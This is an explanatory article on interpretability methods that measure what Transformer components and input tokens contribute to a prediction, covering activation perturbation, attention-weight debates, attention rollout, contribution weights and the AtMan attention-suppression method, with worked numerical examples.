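# Measuring what Transformer components contribute to a prediction by perturbing attention and other internal states

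## What does perturbing part of a Transformer measure?

A Transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of text fragments and produces a probability for every fragment that could come next. Most large language models are Transformers. Anyone with a copy of such a model can print out every number it computes, but the numbers are unlabeled, and a large model produces millions of them for a single sentence. A common way to find out which ones matter is to change some of them partway through the computation, let the rest run, and measure how much the prediction changes. This deliberate change is called a perturbation, and the part of the model it acts on, whether large or small, is called a component.

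### From prompt to prediction

A stock example in this field is the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the expected next word is "Mary". A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and an embedding matrix supplies a vector for each token. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer with vectors of 512 numbers; large models now use thousands.

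Each token position has one vector that passes through the whole network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream at a position equals the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added there.

A layer adds two things in turn. Its attention heads come first. They run in parallel, and each one brings in information from other positions. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron; many papers say feed-forward network) follows and treats each position separately, with a matrix multiplication, a simple non-linear function on every entry and a second matrix multiplication. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps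 essentially like this:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{Attn}^{l,h}(X^{l-1}_{\le i}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $H$ is the number of heads in a layer, and $X_{\le i}$ stacks the streams of all positions up to $i$. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ maps the final position's vector to one number, the logit $z_w$, for each token $w$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities: $p(w) = e^{z_w}/\sum_v e^{z_v}$.

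The equations leave out the normalisation that real models apply to the stream before each block. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), also omits it and notes that interpretability studies often do so to make the sums easier to see. Current models still add each block's output to the stream, as the 2017 design did, but differ from it in smaller ways. Many encode word order by rotating vectors inside the attention heads instead of adding position information to the embeddings, and many use MLP blocks with an extra gating matrix.

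### The attention formula

Heads are the only place where information moves between positions, which makes them a natural target for perturbation. A head multiplies the matrix $X$ of residual stream vectors by three learned matrices to get queries $Q = XW_Q$, keys $K = XW_K$ and values $V = XW_V$, and then computes

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Row $i$ of $Q$ is the query of position $i$, and row $j$ of $K$ is the key of position $j$. Their dot product, divided by $\sqrt{d}$, is the attention score of the link from $i$ to $j$. The softmax turns each row of scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one, and multiplying by $V$ averages the value vectors using those weights. A final output matrix maps that average back to the width of the residual stream. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to a memory with searchable addresses,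 where the weights mark the addresses that match the request and the output is an average of what is stored there. Terminology varies, and Zhang and colleagues use "attention score" for the value after the softmax.

Suppose the last position of a prompt has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three positions. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These scores include a division by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. In the original model $d$ is 64, so the divisor is 8. Without this division, the scores would be 16, 8 and 0, and the first position would take 99.97% of the weight. The dot product of a query and a key with independent entries of unit variance has a variance of $d$, so its typical size is about 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that products of this size push the softmax into a region where gradients are tiny and training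 stalls.

A model must not have access to the next token while it learns to predict it. The causal mask prevents this by setting the score of every link to a later position to $-\infty$ before the softmax. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, those links get zero weight. Researchers can cut an allowed link in the same way. In the example, setting the score of 2 to $-\infty$ changes the weights to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. The other two weights grow even though their scores stay the same, so even a small perturbation of one attention score changes the whole row of weights.

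### The contribution score

Let $m$ be some number that summarises the model's output on prompt $x$, such as the probability of "Mary". The contribution score of a component $c$ is the value of $m$ in the unperturbed run minus its value in the perturbed run:

$$C(c) = m(x) - m\big(x \mid \text{do}(c = \tilde{c})\big)$$

The replacement value is $\tilde{c}$, and "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that the experimenter sets the value directly. The network keeps everything it computed before $c$ and recomputes everything after it from the changed value, with the same weights. If $m$ measures support for the correct answer, a positive score means that the component increased that support, and a negative score means that it reduced it. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) already used both signs, with negative scores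 serving as a form of error analysis.

Perturbing a component measures both its direct effect on the output and its effects through later components. The direct effect alone can be computed from a single run without perturbation. The residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so if the final normalisation is treated as a fixed scaling, the logits split into one term for each head, one for each MLP block and one for the embedding. Ferrando and colleagues give this decomposition. If a head adds 1.0 to the logit of "Mary", and a later MLP block responds to the head's output by adding another 0.5, the head's own term is 1.0, but deleting the head lowers the logit by 1.5. If the MLP block had instead subtracted 0.7 in response, deleting the head would have lowered the logit by only 0.3.

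### Probability, log-probability and logit difference

Most work on language models uses one or more of three output measures. The most familiar is the probability of the correct token. Changes in its natural logarithm, the log-probability, reflect relative changes in probability. If the probability falls from 0.6 to 0.2, it drops by 0.4, and the log-probability drops by $\ln 0.6 - \ln 0.2 = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The usual training loss is the negative log-probability, so it rises by the same 1.10 nats.

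The logit difference is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". The softmax denominator is the same for both tokens and cancels, so the logit difference equals $\ln\big(p(\text{Mary})/p(\text{John})\big)$. Two hypothetical perturbations show how it can give different results from the other measures.

| | Unperturbed run | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
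|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "John" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.033 |
| Score in probability | – | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Score in log-probability | – | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Score in logit difference | – | 2.71 | 0 |

Perturbation A makes the model confuse Mary and John. Perturbation B makes any name less likely, perhaps in favour of "the", but doesn't change the model's preference between Mary and John. For studying how the model picks the right person, A is relevant and B is not, and only the logit difference distinguishes the two.

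*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) adds a mechanical reason for working with logits. Components add to the residual stream, and so to the logits, but how much a change in a logit changes the probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a logit multiplies the odds by 7.39, which raises a probability of 50% to 88% but a probability of 0.2% only to about 1.5%.

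### Why this is an intervention

Almost any internal value will correlate with the output across prompts, because the prompt produces both. A probe detects correlation. It is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to predict some property of the input, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information about that property, but later layers may not use it.

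In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared what a probe can decode with what affects the output of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had to label factual statements "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. They split the activations used by an existing truth probe into features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They then subtracted groups of features from the residual stream and counted flipped answers. Subtracting features that ranked high both for the probe and for the output's sensitivity to them flipped 13% of answers with a group of 16 features and 27% with a group of 54. Subtracting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and subtracting random features flipped 1%.

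On held-out statements, with groups of equal size, the contrast was 12.2% against 8.5%, which is less stark than 27 against 6. The first group was also selected partly by a gradient test of influence on the output, so its higher figure is expected. Still, the features that the probe weighted most heavily were mostly not the ones that changed the answer, and nobody could have learned that from the probe alone. Elazar and colleagues had reached a similar result in 2021 with amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and measures how the model's behaviour changes.

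The formal background is causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through an intermediate variable. In Pearl's example, a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats neurons and attention heads as intermediate variables, like the aspirin. The indirect effect, as defined in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), has the same form as the contribution score above.

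Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To find how much of the increase passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it had taken for "man", and computed the ratio again. To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse". They reported proportional changes in the ratio because the raw ratios varied widely between sentences.

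They also point out that a researcher can run the same model on the same prompt twice, changing only one value, so any difference in output must come from that change. Medical trials have to compare groups instead, because a doctor can never observe the same patient at the same moment both with and without a drug.

### What the experimenter has to choose

That certainty covers only the particular change made, and every method involves several decisions about that change. One is the size of the component to perturb. Whole layers are few and quick to test, but Mueller and colleagues note that knowing a layer matters explains little about how. Single neurons are precise, but many respond to several unrelated things. Attention heads are intermediate in size, and GPT-2 small, a popular test model, has only 144. Directions within an activation can match a human concept more closely than neurons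 do, but finding them requires a separate procedure.

The measurement also depends on which token positions are perturbed, because an attention head has an output at every token. Changing the output only at the final "to" tests what the head adds to the prediction at that point, while changing it at every token also disturbs the information that later layers take from earlier tokens.

The experimenter must then choose a replacement for the original value. Zero is the simplest option, though it may give later layers an input unlike anything they receive in normal use. An average over many inputs is a milder change. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) used this method on models that interpret diagrams, replacing hidden states with the mean over all images and positions in its dataset. This kept the layer's general statistics but removed the details of individual images. Other experiments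 add random noise or use activation patching, which copies in the component's value from a second, contrasting prompt.

The score also depends on the output measure and the number of prompts, so two papers can correctly report different scores for the same head. A score from one prompt describes one prediction. Vig and colleagues averaged their neuron effects over 2,873 sentences about professions, which supports a broader claim. However, an average can hide the effect of a component that helps on half of the sentences and hurts on the other half. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies activation patching to program code, treats a patching result as evidence of a causal contribution under one specified set-up.

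### Scores for tokens and scores for components

Perturbation is also used to answer an older question about which input words a prediction depended on. The basic method, leave-one-out, deletes one token, runs the model again, and records the drop in the output measure. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, note that exact results take one run per token in the prompt, or 10,000 runs for a 10,000-token document. The deleted unit can also be larger than a token. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) removes whole steps from the record of an AI agent's work and compares the average log-probability per token of the agent's later behaviour with and without each step.

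But deleting a word also shifts every later word one position earlier and can leave the sentence ungrammatical. Another approach keeps the token in the prompt and weakens its influence inside the network. Liaw and colleagues do this by masking attention scores, with a suppression level for each token from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully suppressed). They say the field has no agreed way to implement this kind of adjustable suppression.

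Perturbing a model's internal states can still produce a score for the input. If a researcher blocks attention to "Mary" in every head of every layer, the resulting drop measures how much the prediction depended on that word, but it doesn't show which heads carried the information. AtMan, a 2023 method that turns down the attention scores of one input token at a time throughout the network, also produces scores for tokens. If the researcher instead silences one head and leaves the prompt alone, the drop measures that head's contribution, whichever words it drew on.

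## Do attention weights already show which inputs mattered?

Every forward pass produces attention weights, so reading them requires no perturbation. In many papers, researchers have assumed that the tokens with the largest weights mattered most, often shading the words of a text by weight. In 2019 two groups tested this assumption by changing the weights inside trained models and checking whether the predictions changed too.

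### Shuffling, replacing and deleting weights

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studies bidirectional LSTMs, which are recurrent networks, not Transformers. They process a text one word at a time, in both directions, and produce a vector called the hidden state for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a classifier turns that average into a prediction. Each text therefore has one set of attention weights, whereas a Transformer has a set for every head at every position.

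If attention weights explain a prediction, they should rank words much as other measures of importance do, and very different weights should change the prediction. Neither expectation held consistently. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation between weights and gradients averaged 0.37 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation), and the correlation with leave-one-out scores was about 0.30. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65.

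To test the other expectation, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times while holding the rest of the trained model fixed. In one negative review, the largest weight was on "waste", but shuffling changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. For many texts, the weights they found differed from the originals by close to the maximum possible amount. In the same review, the weight could move from "waste" to "was" with no visible effect on the prediction. Detecting diabetes from hospital notes was an exception. A few telling words mark the positive cases, and moving attention away from them did change the answer.

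In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) deleted attention weights in models that sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and reran the classification layer. In recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text, this changed the predicted class in only about 9 to 14% of cases, depending on the dataset. Deleting the largest weight usually had more effect than deleting a random one, so the weights carried some information about which inputs mattered.

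They also deleted items in order of importance until the predicted class changed. Ranking items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight often required fewer deletions than ranking them by the weights themselves. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer deletions on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the weight ranking did. In models without an encoder to mix information between words, the weight ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

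Both papers therefore attribute part of the problem to the encoder. A recurrent network can carry information from "waste" into the hidden state at "was", so attention to a position is not the same as attention to the word there. Transformers have the same problem from the second layer on, because each position's residual stream already contains information from other positions.

### The reply

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepted the weak correlations but did not accept the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without checking whether any trained attention layer would produce them. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and the model combines 179 weights into one number, so many settings would naturally give the same result. The original explanation also isn't false just because another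 one exists.

Wiegreffe and Pinter kept the LSTM design and first checked whether the models needed attention. Fixing every attention weight at the same value lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with a maximum of 1) on a news-topic task only from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped that dataset and a similar one because testing a model that doesn't need its attention weights reveals little about them.

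A whole second model was then trained to match the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. On IMDB it scored 0.906, about the same as the original, with clearly different weights. But the per-text search had exaggerated how easily weights can change without affecting the output.

Finally, they used the weights to guide a much simpler model, which processes each word without its context and averages the results using weights supplied from outside the model. The table gives the simpler model's F1 scores.

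| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Short review sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Second LSTM, trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on anemia, the alternatives are much worse than the original weights. This shows that the original weights pick out words that are informative for the task, but not that those words drove the LSTM's own prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, meaning one that matches what drives the output. They also say that their second model should make researchers cautious about claiming faithfulness.

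Alternative attention weights may be easy to find partly because the tasks were two-way classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train such second models for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but failed to get different weights. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested and notes that the earlier studies mostly used encoder models for classification, not models that generate text.

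### How a large weight can have a small effect

In a Transformer, simple arithmetic is enough to separate weight from effect. The output of one head at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\tilde{v}_j, \qquad \tilde{v}_j = x_j W_V W_O$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $x_j$ is the head's input at position $j$, and $\tilde{v}_j$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix $W_O$. The weight is only half of each term.

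Suppose a head attends to two tokens. Token A has a weight of 0.8 and the value vector (0.5, 0), and token B has a weight of 0.2 and the value vector (0, 4). Multiplying each vector by its weight gives (0.4, 0) for A and (0, 0.8) for B, so B adds twice as much as A with a quarter of the weight. Direction also matters. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" depends only on the second coordinate, A has no direct effect on it, and scaling up A's vector wouldn't change that.

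The head's whole output, (0.4, 0.8), has a length of about 0.9. If the residual stream at that position has a length of 10, removing the head changes the stream by only about 9%.

The effect of removing A also depends on how it is removed. Setting its value vector to zero leaves the output's second coordinate at 0.8. Setting its attention score to $-\infty$ gives B a weight of 1, which raises the second coordinate to 4. So a token whose value vector adds almost nothing to the output can still have a large effect by taking weight away from other tokens.

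In BERT, a Transformer trained to fill in missing words, the separator resembles token A. It is a special token that marks the end of a passage, and many heads put large weights on it. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) multiplied each weight by the length of the vector it scales, a measure now known as value-weighted attention. By this measure the separator contributed little. Its weights and vector lengths had a rank correlation of −0.69, so where one was large the other tended to be small, compared with a correlation of −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The result supports an earlier suggestion that heads attend to the separator when there is no useful information to collect.

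*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, added the residual stream and layer normalisation to the analysis. It split an attention block's output into the part that came from the position itself and the part that came from other positions, then compared their lengths. In BERT-base, other positions accounted for 97% going by attention weights alone, but only 19% on average when value vectors, the residual stream and normalisation were included, with a range from about 1% to 61%. The low average fits BERT's training, in which most tokens only have to be reproduced. Other kinds of model may draw more on other positions.

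### Attention rollout

This leaves open how to combine weights from different layers. A weight in layer 10 refers to a position whose vector already mixes information from many tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced attention rollout, which traces the weights back through the layers to the input tokens.

It averages the weights over all heads in a layer to get a matrix $W^l$. To allow for the residual stream, it then averages $W^l$ with the identity matrix $I$, which links each position only to itself. Finally, it multiplies the results for all $L$ layers:

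$$A^l = \tfrac{1}{2}W^l + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = A^L A^{L-1}\cdots A^1$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s final vector that the method assigns to input token $j$. For example, with two tokens, two layers and a causal mask, the second position might put weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on the first and second positions in layer 1, and 0.2 and 0.8 in layer 2. Averaging with the identity matrix changes these weights to 0.3 and 0.7 in layer 1, and 0.1 and 0.9 in layer 2. Token 1 then contributes 0.1 through the first position in layer 2, and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 through the second position, which mixed in part of token 1 in layer 1. Its rollout score is 0.37, and token 2 gets the remaining 0.63.

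Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout on a small six-layer Transformer without a causal mask that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Raw weights in the last layer had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, and rollout had 0.71. On a pretrained sentiment model, rollout had almost no advantage, with a correlation with gradients of 0.13 compared with 0.09 for raw weights.

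*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test with similarly discouraging results. Masking tokens one at a time in BERT produced effects whose correlation with rollout scores was 0.08 on short review sentences and 0.04 on IMDB. AtMan's developers also compared their method with rollout, among others.

The formula makes these failures less surprising. It leaves out value vectors, output matrices, normalisation and MLP blocks. It also fixes the residual stream's share at one half. In BERT, this gave other positions a 49% share, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues measured 19%. Every entry of $R$ is zero or positive, so rollout can't identify a token that counted against the answer. As Abnar and Zuidema warned, rollout also favours early tokens under a causal mask because more positions can attend to them.

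Depth adds another problem. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) studied Transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements. As they multiplied more layers together, the rows of $R$ became more alike, so each input had nearly the same score for every position. They state that they use rollout to describe how attention spreads information, not as a causal explanation.

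### Contribution weights

Value-weighted attention corrects for length but not direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, include both. Their score for token $j$ in head $h$ is

$$c_{ij}^{(h)} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij}^{(h)}\tilde{v}_j^{(h)}\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}^{(h)}\cdot\frac{\|\tilde{v}_j^{(h)}\|}{\|o_i\|}\cdot\cos\big(o_i,\tilde{v}_j^{(h)}\big)$$

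where $o_i$ is now the summed output of all heads in the layer. The score is the share of that output which the token supplies along the output's own direction. Scores sum to one over all heads and positions, and a negative score means that the token pushed against the result.

In the example above, if the head were the only one in its layer, $\|o_i\|^2$ would be 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8. Token A would then score 0.16/0.8 = 0.2 and token B 0.64/0.8 = 0.8, the reverse of their attention weights. If A's value vector were (0, −0.5) instead, A's term would cancel half of B's, and the scores would be −1 for A and 2 for B.

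Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the scores on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each head, they ranked tokens by their average score over later positions. They then set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero in every layer and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text. They did the same with the bottom-ranked tokens. If the ranking is good, perplexity should rise much more when the top-ranked tokens are zeroed than when the bottom-ranked ones are, which should have little effect.

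On mathematics problems, contribution weights did better than the alternatives in all four models at every removal rate, and raw attention weights did worst. Multiplying by the length of the value vector helped, dividing by the length of the layer's output helped slightly more, and adding direction gave the largest improvement. On question-answering and reasoning tests with LLaMA-3.1-8B, ranking tokens by contribution weight also allowed more low-ranked tokens to be removed before accuracy fell.

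These results exclude attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little content. The sink is usually the first token, which in LLaMA-3.1-8B received 71% of the attention on average but contributed only 14%, because its value vector is short and tends to point away from the others. When the researchers allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the tokens with the largest raw weights made the models collapse at once. They count this as an error in the raw-weight ranking because sinks have no meaning of their own. But by the test's standard, a good ranking puts the most damaging removal first. Just shrinking the first token's value vector also raised perplexity steadily, so a token with a low contribution weight isn't necessarily safe to remove.

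A contribution weight also describes the output of one attention layer, not the final prediction. If only the first coordinate in the two-token example affected the choice between "Mary" and "John", token A would account for the whole direct effect despite its score of 0.2. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) address this for whole heads in a classifier that detects malicious prompts by multiplying each head's share of the residual stream by the head's direct effect on the difference between the two classes' logits.

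Deleting the six heads with the highest combined score for logit effect and share on correctly detected attacks lowered F1 by 0.014, compared with 0.009 for heads chosen by logit effect alone and 0.007 for heads chosen by share alone. On correctly accepted harmless prompts, deleting heads chosen by logit effect alone lowered F1 the most, by 0.015, compared with 0.009 for the combined score. Other researchers keep the raw weights and use ablation results to learn how much each head's weights should count.

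## How does AtMan find the inputs behind a prediction?

Rollout and contribution weights compute their scores from one unperturbed run, whereas AtMan, short for attention manipulation, weakens attention to one input token at a time and measures how much less likely the prediction becomes. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *ATMAN* for models that generate text, including models that also take images as input. Several of them worked at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company that has since built the method into its API.

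### One run for each input token

In the AtMan paper's example, the prompt is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target, meaning the output to be explained, is "fries". The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the model unchanged and record the target's cross-entropy loss, which is its negative log-probability. Here it is 1.72 nats, so the model gives "fries" a probability of $e^{-1.72}$, or 18%.
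2. Choose an input token $i$ and multiply the attention scores of all links to it by $1-f$, before the softmax, in every head of every layer. The suppression factor $f$ is 0.9 in the paper's experiments, so each score shrinks to a tenth of its value.
3. Let the rest of the computation run with the changed scores and record the target's loss again.
4. Subtract the original loss from the new one. The difference is the token's score.
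5. Restore the original attention scores and repeat from step 2 for the next token, until all $n$ tokens have a score.

If $S_{jk}$ is the attention score of the link from position $j$ to position $k$, and $L$ is the target's loss, steps 2 and 4 are

$$\tilde{S}_{jk} = \begin{cases}(1-f)\,S_{jk} & \text{if } k=i\\ S_{jk} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\qquad E_i = L(\text{token } i \text{ suppressed}) - L(\text{unperturbed})$$

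This is the contribution score defined earlier, with the target's log-probability as the output measure.

Suppressing "burgers" had the largest effect of any token, with a value of 14.2. Deiseroth and colleagues call this the word's score, but it appears to be the loss in the suppressed run. The loss would then have risen by 12.48 nats, and the probability of "fries" would have dropped from 18% to less than one in a million. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8, so the suppressed model would have given "fries" a lower probability than random guessing would.

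If a target contains several tokens, AtMan averages their losses. A causal model predicts the next token at every position in the same run, so a longer target needs no extra runs. The target can be a word the researcher chooses or the model's own completion. Each run produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so researchers could reuse the runs for "fries" to explain "ketchup".

The interface described in Aleph Alpha's *Explanation* can return absolute or squared scores, which hides whether a token supported or opposed the target. It can also rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1. Scores of −1, 0 and 3 would become 0, 0.25 and 1, so the token that opposed the target would seem to have no effect, while the one that had no effect would seem to support it.

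### What suppression leaves in place

In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppressing the first token lowers its score to 0.2, and the weights become 0.25, 0.55 and 0.20. The first token still gets a quarter of the head's attention, and the other two share the weight it lost.

AtMan doesn't directly edit the prompt or the value vectors. Deiseroth and colleagues argue that this avoids the unnatural inputs created by blanking out part of a text or image. They are partly right, because each head still outputs a weighted average of value vectors. But the weights aren't ones the model would have computed, and the changes build up from layer to layer.

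A word's score also reflects context that earlier layers brought to its position. Suppressing attention to "burgers" also weakens any information from "Ben likes to eat" at that position, and AtMan attributes the whole effect to "burgers". Attention sinks may also get high scores despite carrying little content, because suppressing them shifts a lot of attention weight to other tokens.

### The link to influence functions

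Deiseroth and colleagues derive their score from influence functions, a tool from statistics for estimating how much a fitted model depends on each piece of its training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted these functions to modern machine learning. The direct way to measure the influence of a training example $z$ is to delete it, train the model again and compare the loss on a test example. An influence function estimates the result without retraining:

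$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\hat\theta$ are the trained parameters, and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters after training without $z$. The gradients $\nabla L$ are with respect to the parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss.

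The simplest case is a model with one parameter that learns the average of its training data by minimising squared error. If the data are 1, 2 and 6, it learns 3. Training without the 6 would give 1.5. The same approximation, applied to the parameter instead of the loss, predicts a change of $(3-6)/3 = -1$ and so gives 2. The predicted change is in the right direction but too small, because the method extends a straight line from an infinitesimal change in the example's weight. The error shrinks as the training set grows. For a classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang retrained the model leaving out one image at a time from the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

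AtMan keeps the left-hand side of the equation but replaces $\hat\theta_{-z}$ with the original model running under suppressed attention. Deiseroth and colleagues say that this approximates a model that never saw the perturbed input in training, but they don't derive the approximation. AtMan suppresses a token in the prompt rather than removing a training example, and it leaves the weights unchanged. It also shrinks attention scores by 90%, which is far from an infinitesimal change. The link is therefore best read as an analogy.

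AtMan's score is a valid measure of how one specified change affects one prediction, whether or not a retrained model would behave the same way. The method can identify "burgers" as the word in the prompt that led to "fries", but not the training texts from which the model learned to connect the two.

### Amplifying a token to steer the text

A negative $f$ makes the multiplier $1-f$ larger than 1, which usually strengthens attention to the token. In the example, setting $f=-1$ for the second token doubles its score, changing the scores from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 2, 0) and raising the token's weight from 0.24 to 0.47.

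If the model keeps generating text with the changed scores, the text changes too. Deiseroth and colleagues used a prompt in which Lucas likes soccer and math, and moved the continuation towards or away from either subject by amplifying or suppressing its word. In a similar example from Aleph Alpha's *Attention manipulation (AtMan)*, the model followed a sentence about liking soccer and basketball by writing that Lucas would play soccer today. With "soccer" suppressed, it wrote that he would play basketball with his friends. In another example, someone had bought a game and a party hat and, in the original continuation, planned to wear the hat while playing the game. When "game" was amplified, the plan no longer included the hat.

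These examples matter for the explanations because AtMan's scores measure the same shift in the model's predictions. When suppressing "soccer" leads to a fluent sentence about basketball, the loss on "soccer" rises because the model predicts another plausible answer, not because its output has become incoherent. But a few chosen examples don't show how often this happens. A loss of 14.2 on "fries" could come from either kind of change, and checking would require looking at what the model predicted instead.

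### Evidence repeated across an image

Suppressing one token at a time works when the evidence for the target appears only once, which is rare in images. MAGMA, the main vision-language model in the paper, converts a picture into 144 tokens, which Aleph Alpha's interface treats as a 12 × 12 grid of patches. A panda may cover dozens of them. If the model can recognise the panda from any of several patches, suppressing one barely changes the loss, so every patch gets a low score.

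The way attention weights are computed adds to the problem. Suppose a head attends to ten patches. Three show the panda and have scores of 2, and the other seven show background and have scores of 0. The panda patches get 76% of the weight. Suppressing one of them lowers their combined share only to 70%, because the other two gain much of the weight it loses.

Deiseroth and colleagues therefore suppress similar tokens together, which they call correlated token suppression. They compare the embeddings $t_i$ and $t_k$ of two tokens by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

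$$r_{ik} = \frac{t_i\cdot t_k}{\|t_i\|\,\|t_k\|}$$

When the method suppresses token $i$, it multiplies the attention scores for every token $k$ by

$$(1-f) + f\,(1-r_{ik}) = 1 - f\,r_{ik} \quad\text{if } r_{ik}\ge\kappa, \qquad\text{and by } 1 \text{ otherwise.}$$

The left-hand expression moves the multiplier from $1-f$, which is full suppression, to 1, which is no change, as similarity falls from 1 to 0. With $f=0.9$, the chosen token has a similarity of 1 to itself and gets a multiplier of 0.1. A token with a similarity of 0.9 gets 0.19, and one with a similarity of 0.7 gets 0.37. The threshold $\kappa$ is 0.7, so a token with a similarity of 0.69 gets a multiplier of 1 and keeps its full score. Without a threshold, suppressing one token would strengthen attention to tokens with negative similarity to it. For example, a token with a similarity of −0.5 would get a multiplier of 1.45.

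In the ten-patch example, suppose the other two panda patches have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the chosen one. The chosen patch's score falls to 0.2, and the other two fall to 0.38 and 0.56. The three patches' combined share of attention drops from 76% to 39%. The model now has much less evidence for "panda", so the loss can rise.

On photographs with labelled objects, suppressing one patch at a time only occasionally marked the object and often marked a patch at the edge of the image. Deiseroth and colleagues suspect that information collects in these edge patches as it passes through the layers. Correlated suppression removed all the edge marks in their example images and clearly improved both precision and recall across the dataset.

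A drawback of correlated suppression is that a patch's score also reflects everything that resembles it. If two patches have identical embeddings, suppressing either one makes the same change, so both get the same score even if the model used only one. The same applies to repeated words in models that don't add position information to their embeddings. If "burgers" appears twice, you can't tell from the scores which occurrence mattered.

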